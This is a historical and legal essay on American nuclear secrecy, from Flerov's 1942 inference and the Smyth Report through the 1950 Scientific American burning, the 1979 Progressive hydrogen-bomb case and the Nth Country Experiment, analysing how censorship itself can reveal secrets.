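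The Americans had also failed to respond to Flerov's own discovery. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, quotes his remark from a book by the American weapons physicist Herbert York.

Breit's committee could keep papers out of print, but it could not hide the drop in publications in a busy field. Flerov learned from that drop that someone thought the subject worth hiding, so in Bostrom's terms the committee withheld the data but gave away the idea. Only a physicist who followed the field would notice the drop in the journals, but anyone could read about the censorship in a news magazine. TIME reported that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship", that atom-smashing research at the University of California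 was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it appeared monthly instead of twice a month.

Flerov first wrote to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, who did not answer, and then to Stalin in April 1942. According to *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a British government report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible, along with information about a German project. Flerov's reasoning was correct, but according to The New York Review of Books, this intelligence mattered more than his letter in Stalin's decision to restart nuclear research.

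### The Smyth Report

Complete secrecy could not continue once the bomb had been used. From early 1944, officials of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, planned what they would tell the public afterwards. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Energy Department history, they expected that releasing some information would make it easier to keep the rest secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account of it. The War Department released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

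Under the rules they followed, Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, could include information if it was essential to understanding the project, if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, or if it had no significance for producing bombs. Applying the second condition meant judging, line by line, whether scientists could get the information without the book.

*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) follows the drafts of the report's chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Smyth first wrote with little regard for secrecy, expecting to cut later. In April 1945 he told the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that all the ordnance work, meaning the work on the bomb itself, had to be cut. Groves also wanted to leave out the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could hardly do such work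 without supplies that only the project had. Smyth admitted he was not entirely clear how to apply this test. Basic nuclear physics could stay, which made the bomb look like the physicists' achievement, and chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years.

Even the report's title was secret, so officials planned to stamp "Atomic Bombs" on it in red just before they distributed it. In the rush almost nobody did, and the report went out under its subtitle of more than twenty words.

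Smyth and Groves wanted the book for nearly opposite reasons. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. Groves wrote in the foreword that the volume contained everything he could safely release, and threatened "severe penalties under the Espionage Act" for anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, the report was meant to show journalists and former project workers what was secret and what was not. Thousands of those workers were about to go home, and they could now repeat what was in the book and refuse to answer other questions. Groves also asked Smyth to add more names, because he feared that people who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

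The decision to publish was still difficult. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) quotes a diary, apparently that of Secretary of War Henry Stimson, in which he calls a carefully prepared statement "the lesser evil". He hoped it would draw attention away from other people who might talk.

Some critics thought Groves had protected the wrong things. He kept the details secret but released the general picture, including which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he expected newspapers to report it anyway. The critics replied that a new programme most needs the general picture, since it shows which methods are worth funding, and that anyone who pursued the right method would discover the details. Even Szilard attacked the report, though Wellerstein thinks he did so mainly to criticise Groves.

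The Soviets read the report closely and soon published a Russian translation. The Army had printed about 1,000 copies in August 1945. Before Princeton University Press published its edition in September, someone cut a sentence about an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the sentence. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who compared the translation with the originals in 1948, concluded that a Soviet expert had studied the text in great detail. If so, the deletion may have drawn attention to the problem. However, the British edition of 1945 also kept the sentence, so the translators need not have had one of the rare Army copies.

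What the Soviets learned from the Smyth Report is harder to determine because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for them, had already sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before the report came out. According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet scientists used both secret and public information, including the report, to choose between possible methods. Von Hippel says other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Bernstein thinks it mainly revealed how hard the materials were to produce.

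Both views could be true if the report helped some readers more than others. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, had not been allowed to share the earlier intelligence from Britain with other scientists, but anyone could read a published book. The report probably added little for the few people who had seen Fuchs's material and more for the many scientists and engineers who had not. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled having a copy for two nights in a labour camp, and later lecturing on it to a scientific society that prisoners had set up in their cell.

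### How the law made information secret from birth

The Smyth Report set a temporary boundary on what could be published, so in November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer and Lawrence, doubted that concealing scientific information could protect the country for long. It sorted the project's work into topics to release at once, topics whose release would serve the country's long-term interests, and topics to keep secret. By the end of 1946 reviewers had released about 500 documents, which many scientists outside the project thought insignificant.

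Congress was meanwhile preparing a permanent law. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill in December 1945 with a section on the "dissemination" of information. By the time President Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, the section was about the "control" of information. One reason for the change was the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946. In *Liminal 1946* (2013), Wellerstein writes that Groves was not very concerned about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. But the news helped him because it badly damaged the campaign against secrecy.

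The Act created the category of Restricted Data. The definition, as Congress reworded it in 1954, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category.

The doctrine that such information is born secret follows from this wording. Ordinarily a document becomes classified when an official decides that it needs protection. Under the Act, all information in the field is restricted from the start, and officials decide only what to release. The phrase "all data" also makes no distinction between government laboratories and private citizens. On a literal reading, a person who works out something about a weapon from library books has created Restricted Data, even if no official ever hears of it.

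In the early years of the Atomic Energy Act, physicists feared that publishing any research finding might break the law. There were calls for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over from the Army in 1947, to publish lists of what was not restricted. In the 1960s, the two physicists who tried to design a bomb from public sources in the Nth Country Experiment still needed security clearances to cover any ideas they came up with themselves.

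Bernstein describes another physicist, Keith Brueckner, who worked with a private company on fusion power. In 1969 Brueckner applied for three patents and learned that his ideas were classified, because weapons scientists had already had them. But because their work was secret, he could also argue that his own was independent and perhaps came first. He filed a dozen more applications before the two sides reached a compromise.

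The government has made an exception to the doctrine for some new methods of separating isotopes, a step in producing bomb material. Research on these methods can stay unclassified until one shows a reasonable prospect of yielding practical quantities. It remains unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to restrict a private person's ideas from the moment they arise, because the 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine ended before a higher court could rule.

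### The burning of *Scientific American*

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped an issue of *Scientific American* without a court order. Truman had decided in January to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which relies on fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and is much more powerful than the atomic bomb. The commission told its scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects, according to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). *Scientific American*, which Gerard Piel had relaunched two years earlier with scientists as its authors, was running four articles on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, wrote the second, for the April issue. He explained the physics of fusion and asked the country to reconsider the bomb, or at least to promise not to use it first.

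Bethe had shown his draft to colleagues, and the commission saw it. The printer had run off about 3,000 copies by the time the commission's telegram forbidding publication arrived. Piel asked for specific objections, and officials replied that any details could compromise national security. They eventually allowed the article to appear with four cuts, but the copies already printed were burned and the article's type was melted down.

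Accounts differ on how willingly the magazine took part. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* says the government "raided the offices" to destroy every printed issue. Dan Vergano, in an opinion article for Scientific American, writes that a commission agent named Alvin Ryan seized and burned the copies on 20 March. The historian Alfred McCoy, in a 2020 article for Scientific American, describes a negotiation in which Donald Miller, one of Piel's partners, asked the security officers what to do with the printed copies. Miller then suggested burning them himself, because someone might piece shredded ones back together.

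McCoy's version is the most convincing, although it relies on Piel's memory. If Piel had wanted to look like the victim of a raid, he would hardly have invented the detail that his own partner proposed the fire. McCoy's version also fits most of Vergano's account, since an agent can supervise a burning that the owners have agreed to. MuckRock's article is the least reliable of the three because it says that the entire print run burned, when only 3,000 copies did and the magazine had a circulation of just over 100,000. Although the owners agreed to the burning, Piel had little choice, because the officials he faced were backed by the Atomic Energy Act and would not tell him what was wrong with the magazine's article.

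Piel then rang the *New York Times* because he thought someone might leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, and he wanted the public to hear his side first. The story ran on the front page on 1 April. Piel claimed that the deleted statements included information already in print, and said, "Strict compliance with the commission's policies would mean that we could not teach physics." He threatened to take any further censorship to the Supreme Court.

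The deletions look pointless if Piel was right about them. But Bernstein, who knew Bethe well and thought nobody was more scrupulous about secrets, says the commission regarded an article on the subject by such a man as a revelation in itself. A foreign physicist might find several competing guesses about the hydrogen bomb in print and be unable to choose between them. If Bethe repeated one, the physicist would have a good idea which to take seriously. This worry was reasonable, but it applied to almost anything Bethe wrote about the bomb, and the commission let the rest of the article appear under his name.

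The commission got its four cuts, but foreign governments could learn from a front-page story that the article had contained something considered sensitive enough to burn. There is little sign that the Soviets needed the help. Holloway found that what Fuchs had told the Soviets about the hydrogen bomb was misleading, and he found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet physicists worked out their own design and tested it in August 1953.

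## Could a court stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb?

The Atomic Energy Commission censored *Scientific American* in 1950 without going to court, because the magazine's owners gave way. In 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, refused to withhold an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy, the commission's successor, asked a federal judge to block publication, and he did so for six months. By the time the government dropped the case, anyone following it could have learned things about the bomb that they could not have learned from the article alone.

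### The Pentagon Papers standard

The judge had two Supreme Court cases to guide him. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court treated prior restraint as almost always unconstitutional, but said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing where its troops were or when their ships would sail. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Court ruled six to three against the administration because it had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint.

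The six justices did not agree on what would have met that burden. Potter Stewart thought the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he wrote in *New York Times v. United States* that he could not say disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Lawyers came to treat this sentence as the test. It is demanding because "surely" rules out harm that might never happen, and "direct" and "immediate" seem to rule out harm that depends on what other people decide to do over the following years. William Brennan warned in his own opinion that the ruling did not approve even of temporary restraining orders in later cases.

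### Morland's article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former air force officer who had taken only a few science courses at university. In 1978 *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Sam Day, asked him for an article on secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. He spent six months interviewing Energy Department officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and reading through the *Congressional Record*. He usually told people who he was and what he was writing. When Congressman Ronald Dellums sent the department questions about plutonium on Morland's behalf, officials classified the questions.

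In February 1979 Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government-funded research centre near Chicago that did not design weapons. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues 1981), their later account of the case, is partisan in the magazine's favour, but it is also very detailed and often critical of Morland. The physicists found serious technical errors in the draft, and some ideas that were new to them and seemed plausible. They could not tell whether it described a real weapon. It contained none of the measurements a designer would need, and they thought a country starting from it would have to spend billions of dollars on development.

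Most of the four thought publishing the article would do no harm, but that Morland could have criticised secrecy with much less detail. One of them, George Stanford, worried that the article would take away some of the bomb's mystique and prompt a country to begin research. Day had heard this argument before and rejected it. He thought the mystique did nothing to deter foreign governments and mainly kept the American public from asking questions, so dispelling it was one of the best reasons to publish.

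Another draft went to a graduate student at MIT, who gave it to George Rathjens, a political scientist there. For years, Rathjens had challenged his students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had managed it. He called the magazine and urged the editors not to print the article. When they refused, he sent his copy to the Energy Department.

The editors then sent the final version to the department themselves and asked it to check the article for accuracy. It arrived on 27 February according to the judge's opinion (Warren 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*), or in early March according to DeVolpi and colleagues. On 1 March the department's general counsel rang to ask the magazine not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, offered to help the editors rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer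 replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

The government sued on 8 March. Madison's only federal judge stepped aside because he was a friend of the magazine, and Robert Warren of Milwaukee took the case. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order. The next day the Energy Secretary, James Schlesinger, telephoned editors at four large newspapers to reassure them and to discourage anyone from printing the article elsewhere. The *New York Times* was fairly sympathetic to the judge at first, and on 11 March it called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price" for a monthly magazine. Two weeks later it had concluded that the government had failed to prove its case.

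### What each side argued

Both sides made their case mostly in affidavits, written statements made under oath. The most important ones were secret, and the magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read them. Morland and the editors declined clearances because they would have had to sign agreements that restricted what they could publish. As a result, the lawyers could not tell their clients what the government had said about the article.

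The government argued that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. It admitted that some of the facts were public, but said that Morland had brought them together and explained how they fitted, which not everyone could necessarily do. Hans Bethe, whose *Scientific American* article the commission had cut in 1950, gave an affidavit for the government. He said that the design ideas in Morland's manuscript were not in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. The defence cited Bethe's 1950 article as one of its public sources.

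The magazine's lawyers replied that any diligent person could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. They added that the country was not at war and that the government was only guessing what foreign readers might do. Knoll argued that publication would help the United States by showing that its security did not depend on secrecy.

Stewart's test was hard for the government to meet because it required a sure and immediate injury. For the article to cause a disaster, a foreign government would have to read it, decide to build a hydrogen bomb, spend years and a great deal of money on the work, and then use the weapon or threaten to. Even the Secretary of Defense spoke only of "a substantial increase in the risk" of the bomb's spread.

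The government argued that the Pentagon Papers were different because they were history, while the hydrogen bomb was a weapon in current use. Congress had also passed a law, the Atomic Energy Act, that allowed judges to stop the disclosure of Restricted Data. Under the Act, it did not matter that Morland had never held a clearance or stolen a document, because the information was born secret. James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*'s general counsel during the Pentagon Papers case, objected to this theory in the *New York Law Journal* three days before the hearing. In *Born Classified* (Goodale 1979), he pointed out that the government only had to show that the information met the Act's definition of Restricted Data and that the magazine published it with the knowledge the law required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

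### Warren's "disparity of risk"

After the hearing on 26 March, Warren sided with the government. He did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that took a large and sophisticated industry and a team of able scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches. As an example, he cited a French team doing fission research in the late 1930s that left an elementary step out of its equations, which no other physicist noticed for about a year. He concluded that once people have the basic concepts, the rest "may easily follow", which is hard to reconcile with his point about industry.

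The judge's main argument compared two mistakes, whose difference he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Nobody could correct the other mistake, because wrongly allowing the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He therefore treated publication like the reporting of troop movements in wartime.

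Warren said the government had met Stewart's test, but he restated the test without the word "surely". Elsewhere in the ruling he relied on the "likelihood" of direct, immediate and irreparable injury. He wrote in the body of his opinion that the article "could possibly" speed up another country's work, but in his formal findings he wrote that it "will result" in immediate damage. He gave no new evidence to explain the change.

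The disparity of risk is a flawed argument because it hardly depends on how likely the disaster is. If a judge lets the size of the loss settle the question, any chance above zero would justify censorship. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If an article raises the chance of that war by one in a million, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and most people would cut a few paragraphs to prevent that. At one in a trillion, the expected toll is one ten-thousandth of a death, and it would be very strange to censor anyone over it. Warren never estimated the chance, and it is hard to see where he could have found a good estimate.

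A judge who applied this rule consistently would have to stop a great deal of publishing. The Smyth Report identified which methods of making bomb material had worked, so it had at least a small chance of bringing a future war closer. So did the 1939 papers on fission, Bethe's article even after the cuts, and many physics textbooks. The rule would also apply outside physics. In a brief that impressed Warren, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA, then a new technique for altering genes, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss. Under Warren's rule, a court could stop any technical paper in that field if an expert could describe a path, however unlikely, from the paper to an epidemic.

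The rule can also count against the injunction. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that secrecy kept Americans from debating the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, and that the country may have missed a chance to ban such weapons by agreement. Knoll thought secrecy was still making the country less safe in 1979. If there is even a slight chance they were right, suppressing the article also carried some risk of annihilation. A judge who looks only at the size of the worst outcome then can't choose between the two sides, because the worst outcome is the same for both.

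Besides the scale of the possible harm, Warren relied on his findings that key concepts in the article were not in print anywhere else, that they could significantly shorten some countries' work on a hydrogen bomb, and that the magazine could criticise secrecy without them. With these findings, his argument becomes an ordinary and reasonable weighing of harms, but it depends heavily on whether he had the facts right. He decided them from written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts. He also turned down the American Civil Liberties Union's suggestion of an independent panel to advise him, saying that it would merely "proliferate the opinions of experts".

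Nobody can take back a published article, which justifies a short delay much better than a long ban. A monthly magazine loses little by waiting two weeks while a judge looks into the danger. After that, the government should have to show more than how terrible the worst case would be.

Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction and first offered mediation. Two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge would have had ten days to look for a compromise on the deletions. The magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, told him the editors' First Amendment rights were not negotiable, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (The Press, 1979). Warren said he was disappointed, as he had hoped to avoid setting "a dangerous precedent", and issued the injunction the same day.

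### What the lawsuit gave away

To win the injunction, the government had to show that Morland was right. Before the case, the Argonne physicists could say only that his general layout seemed reasonable. Then officials stated in public affidavits that he had described American hydrogen bombs correctly, if incompletely. One affidavit, which *The Progressive* later printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, called the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything yet published. Warren repeated this in his findings and added that no correct description of the American type of weapon was publicly available. Several drafts had already gone out for review, and anyone who obtained one could now learn that officials considered it accurate.

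In April the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, whose subcommittee dealt with nuclear proliferation, to complain that the government had breached its own security. Several weeks later the subcommittee asked the Energy Department for comment, and the department responded by classifying the letter. In June the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied the government and printed the letter.

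Meanwhile, the magazine's supporters were looking for public sources to show that the secret was already out. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found weapons progress reports from the 1950s on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified them by mistake. The government removed and reclassified the reports and, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, also closed the library. On 11 June both sides formally agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

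These reports were a bigger leak than Morland's article. Even the government described them as authoritative, and they had been available to any visitor for several years. Warren could not tell from the evidence whether foreign scientists or spies had seen them. If they had not, they could now learn from the lawsuit that such reports existed and were reliable.

On 15 June Warren refused the magazine's request to lift the injunction. He ruled that an official's mistake had not put the reports into the public domain, and that the government could restrict information again after releasing it. He was also unimpressed by the newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles the defence had collected, which the government dismissed as "literature of speculation". He saw a marked difference between merely mentioning many concepts that may or may not matter and specifying the three that a designer needs,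 which are all named in his order as now published.

The distinction is sound, and it is the strongest part of the government's case. The Atomic Energy Commission had worried in 1950 that foreign physicists would learn from Bethe which guess to believe. But Bethe had worked on the bomb, while Morland was a freelance writer who had taken a few science courses, so foreign physicists had little reason to believe Morland until the government sued.

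Critics replied that a physicist could work out the secret without Morland's help. In an affidavit, apparently by Theodore Postol of Argonne, the defence said that everything in the article would follow from well-known physical principles. A government expert answered that those principles did not "compel" anyone to arrive at all of Morland's conclusions. Both may have been right. Warren found that public information suggested several possible designs, so a good physicist might well have reached the correct one without knowing it was correct. If so, the most valuable thing left to protect was confirmation of the correct design, which the government had already provided.

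### The Hansen letter

Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had used this sort of confirmation to judge a contest for hydrogen bomb designs drawn from public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the winner would be the first design that the department classified.

In August 1979 Hansen wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy that included a design of his own, to show how much an amateur could deduce. He had not seen Morland's article, so his letter is decent evidence for the critics. But he may have had some help from the lawsuit, because a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had sent him a copy of the Argonne letter, which discussed what the government had confirmed.

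Hansen gave copies of his letter to several newspapers. The Energy Department classified the letter and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*. The *Chicago Tribune*, a mainstream newspaper, told the government that it would print parts of the letter and dared it to intervene. The Madison *Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin paper, was the first to print the letter, on 16 September.

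The government then dropped the case against *The Progressive*, saying that Hansen's letter had revealed the secret. It also had other reasons to stop. When three appeals judges heard the magazine's challenge a few days earlier, government lawyers had made a new argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. Newspapers intensely disliked this argument. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the letter let the government withdraw without risking a defeat on the born secret doctrine. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) without deciding it.

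When the government gave up its case, its lawyers asked the court to protect their secret filings, because some of the material in them was more sensitive than the Morland article they were meant to suppress, according to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. The Justice Department also investigated whether government scientists had leaked secrets to the people who wrote the stories on the bomb, and announced a year later that it would prosecute nobody.

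The government's case delayed Morland's article by six months, to the November 1979 issue, but also helped him improve it. A month later he published corrections, using what he had learned during the case from the Los Alamos documents, Hansen's letter and other sources.

There is little sign of the damage that Warren expected. He counted five countries with hydrogen bombs in 1979. In 2015 the same five were still the only ones that said they had them, according to an article by the New York Times reporter William Broad, reprinted as *Hydrogen bomb physicist's book runs afoul of energy department* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser). Experts suspected that Israel had some too, and North Korea has since claimed to have tested one. If Morland's article helped, the result took more than thirty-five years to appear, whereas Warren had called the injury immediate. This does not show that the article was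 useless to weapons designers, because secret programmes do not disclose which sources they used.

Other routes may matter more than print. *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case* (Wisconsin Project), a nonproliferation group's talk at an anniversary conference on the case, argued that the problem had become keeping information about the bomb from getting out. Its example was Libya, which had bought a workable bomb design. Such a design gives a buyer much more than the general concepts Morland described.

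### The doctrine since 1979

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's deductions secret, whether technical information deserves less protection than other speech, or whether a judge may replace Stewart's "surely" with "likely". Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. That is true in that lawyers can cite it, but a preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, and no appeals court upheld this one.

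Later disputes have mostly involved former government employees, over whom officials already had more power before the *Progressive* case. In a suit that began in 1972, officials won a permanent injunction against a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer. In 2001 Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos employee, went to court over a manuscript about his visits to China. According to his lawyers' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2001), the Energy Department first tried to block parts of it but withdrew its opposition once he agreed to delete or change some wording. Other agencies continued to oppose publication, relying on the secrecy agreement he had signed. The case therefore did not test whether the government can use the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication by someone who never signed such an agreement, and no court seems to have ruled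 on that since.

The dispute over Kenneth Ford's memoir is the clearest example of how the department now behaves. Ford had worked on the first hydrogen bomb as a young physicist from 1950 to 1952. When he was writing *Building the H Bomb: A Personal History*, a historian at the department suggested that he submit it for review, and he did in July 2014. An official replied in August that the reviewers were "quite taken" with the manuscript but had some concerns. In November the department sent him a list of 60 passages that "must be removed", about 10 per cent of the book.

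Ford answered all 60 objections, as he explained in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015). Some passages dealt with events before or after he had a clearance, and others repeated what people with clearances had already published. The department wanted him to remove the dimensions of the first test device, although Los Alamos had given him an unclassified photograph of it with a person and a jeep alongside for scale. He offered a few small changes, such as writing in two places that a bomb had "reportedly" rather than "in fact" produced an explosion of a certain size. This change fits the department's concern about confirmation, because a former insider who writes "in fact" is vouching for the figure rather than only repeating it.

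The talks ended in January 2015 without agreement, and Ford published in March. His publisher, World Scientific of Singapore, was nervous and asked for a minor change to the contract, but went ahead. Secrecy News (2015), a newsletter by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, contrasted the department's restraint with the *Progressive* case. Officials had asked for extensive cuts but did not try to compel Ford or interfere with publication.

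In one respect the government had a stronger case against Ford than against Morland, since Ford had held a clearance and readers had good reason to trust him. Aftergood noted that the department still had legal authority over the book, because the Act lets officials rather than physicists decide what counts as Restricted Data. But using that authority would have drawn attention to the passages the department wanted to hide. The newspaper story about the dispute alone sent *Building the H Bomb* to the top of Amazon's physics list. The department's usual policy is not to comment when nuclear secrets appear in public, and it declined to comment on the book.

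Ford later wondered what would have happened if he had never submitted the manuscript. The department would probably have said nothing. Instead, he spent half a year arguing over material that was mostly public already. Writers who had never held a clearance could print much the same facts without asking permission.

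## How far can a skilled reader get from published sources alone?

The two sides in the *Progressive* case disagreed about how much a good physicist could work out from a library. The government had already funded an experiment on much the same question. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the country's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, had a few young physicists try to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. The laboratory concluded that they had succeeded, but nobody built the bomb, and people still argue about how well it would have worked.

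### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s American intelligence analysts worried about which country would be fourth to get the bomb. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to write about an "Nth country", because they did not know how many others would follow (National Security Archive, 2025). President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Archive, a research institute in Washington, published newly declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment in January 2025.

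Livermore wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists" who knew nothing about weapons could produce a credible design. Under the rules described in Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, the physicists were to imagine that they worked for a small nation that wanted a few bombs to strengthen its position in foreign affairs. The design had to have a "militarily significant yield", an explosion large enough to matter in war, but nobody gave them a figure.

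In May 1964 the laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and had come to Livermore to do other research. They worked on the bomb half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer with a new doctorate from Wisconsin, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had seen a chain reaction modelled with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had studied liquid helium. At his interview he tried to bring up all the nuclear physics he knew, and he did not understand until he arrived why the interviewer did not mind how little that was.

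The physicists could read anything unclassified, though their own notes counted as Restricted Data. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden later described looking up one subject after another in the library and stumbling across more. The museum adds that Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to spread civilian nuclear technology, had made much useful material public.

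It was harder to shield the physicists from the experts around them. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, mention the danger of "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". So the physicists put every technical request in writing, and a committee of Livermore staff replied in writing, using only open information and volunteering nothing. Frank, the veteran weapons designer who coordinated these exchanges, compared the committee to a New Englander who is asked whether a road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the tourist is heading away from it.

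Dobson and Selden kept a list of possible leaks. One colleague began to tell Dobson the most surprising thing he had learned about hydrogen bombs, and Dobson cut him off and walked away. Another time, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out before anyone had declassified them, and the physicists learned from this that the topic was important to the laboratory. They pointed out that none of these incidents would have counted as a leak if it had involved someone who knew nothing about weapons. Officials gave away similar hints in the *Progressive* case.

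The work started slowly. Dobson and Pipkorn mostly worked separately, so they duplicated some of it, and they put off asking for help because they did not want to look foolish. They and Selden had a first complete design by December 1965. They expected to finish in another month or two, but it took most of 1966. They later wrote that they would have submitted an earlier version if they had known how long it would take.

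The project took three person-years, but it is unclear how much of that went into the design. The 1967 report says that writing up the results took half a person-year, but the 1969 report says that the final report and other documentation took almost half of the total. The design therefore took between one and a half and two and a half person-years.

The laboratory tested the bomb by calculation in April 1967. China had become the fifth nuclear power in 1964, so the committee celebrated "N = 6" with a small party for the physicists and a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and Selden then gave a secret briefing in Washington and at the weapons laboratories, in the style of a television news programme.

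### Would the bomb have worked?

Stober writes in *No Experience Necessary* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2003) that the Nth Country Experiment showed that beginners could design "a working atom bomb". Wellerstein disagrees in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), saying that the released text contains no evidence of this. He cites a critique by two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who had computer programs that the designers lacked. Their calculations disagreed with the designers' figures, and they called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". The Energy Department has blacked out most of the rest.

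Dobson remembered Frank telling him and Selden, after their last briefing, that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Frank said it would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima, but an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this covers a wide range of yields. Wellerstein guesses a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima. Dobson's long wait to hear this is also odd because, according to both official reports, the laboratory had already given the designers their test results. Perhaps those results were only the measurements they had asked for, without an overall verdict on the design.

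The records published in 2025 slightly strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. When Frank introduced the briefing, he told officials that the experiment had been successful and that this fact was unclassified. In a notice, the State Department said the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Wellerstein was writing about the 1967 report, in which only the designers seem to expect the bomb to work. These records show that at least one expert agreed with them. But without a definition of a militarily significant yield, Frank could have called the design a success even if the explosion would have been much weaker than the designers predicted. The surviving parts of the critique fit this reading, since they dispute the size of the explosion and never say that the bomb would have failed.

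### What the experiment left out

When someone at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because Livermore chose its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had the laboratory's computers, and weapons experts to carry out any calculation they could describe clearly. They knew, too, that a bomb was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off".

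In other ways a real programme would have had an easier task. The designers were not allowed to discuss their ideas with the laboratory's experts, and Frank thought they had missed the "vital feedback process" of defending their work to equally talented colleagues. A government could also hire more than three people and let them work full-time. Three person-years is therefore one result under unusual conditions, and a real country might need more or less.

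The laboratory also kept manufacturing and procurement out of the experiment by telling the designers to assume that they could have any material in any shape. The experiment therefore shows only how hard the bomb was to design.

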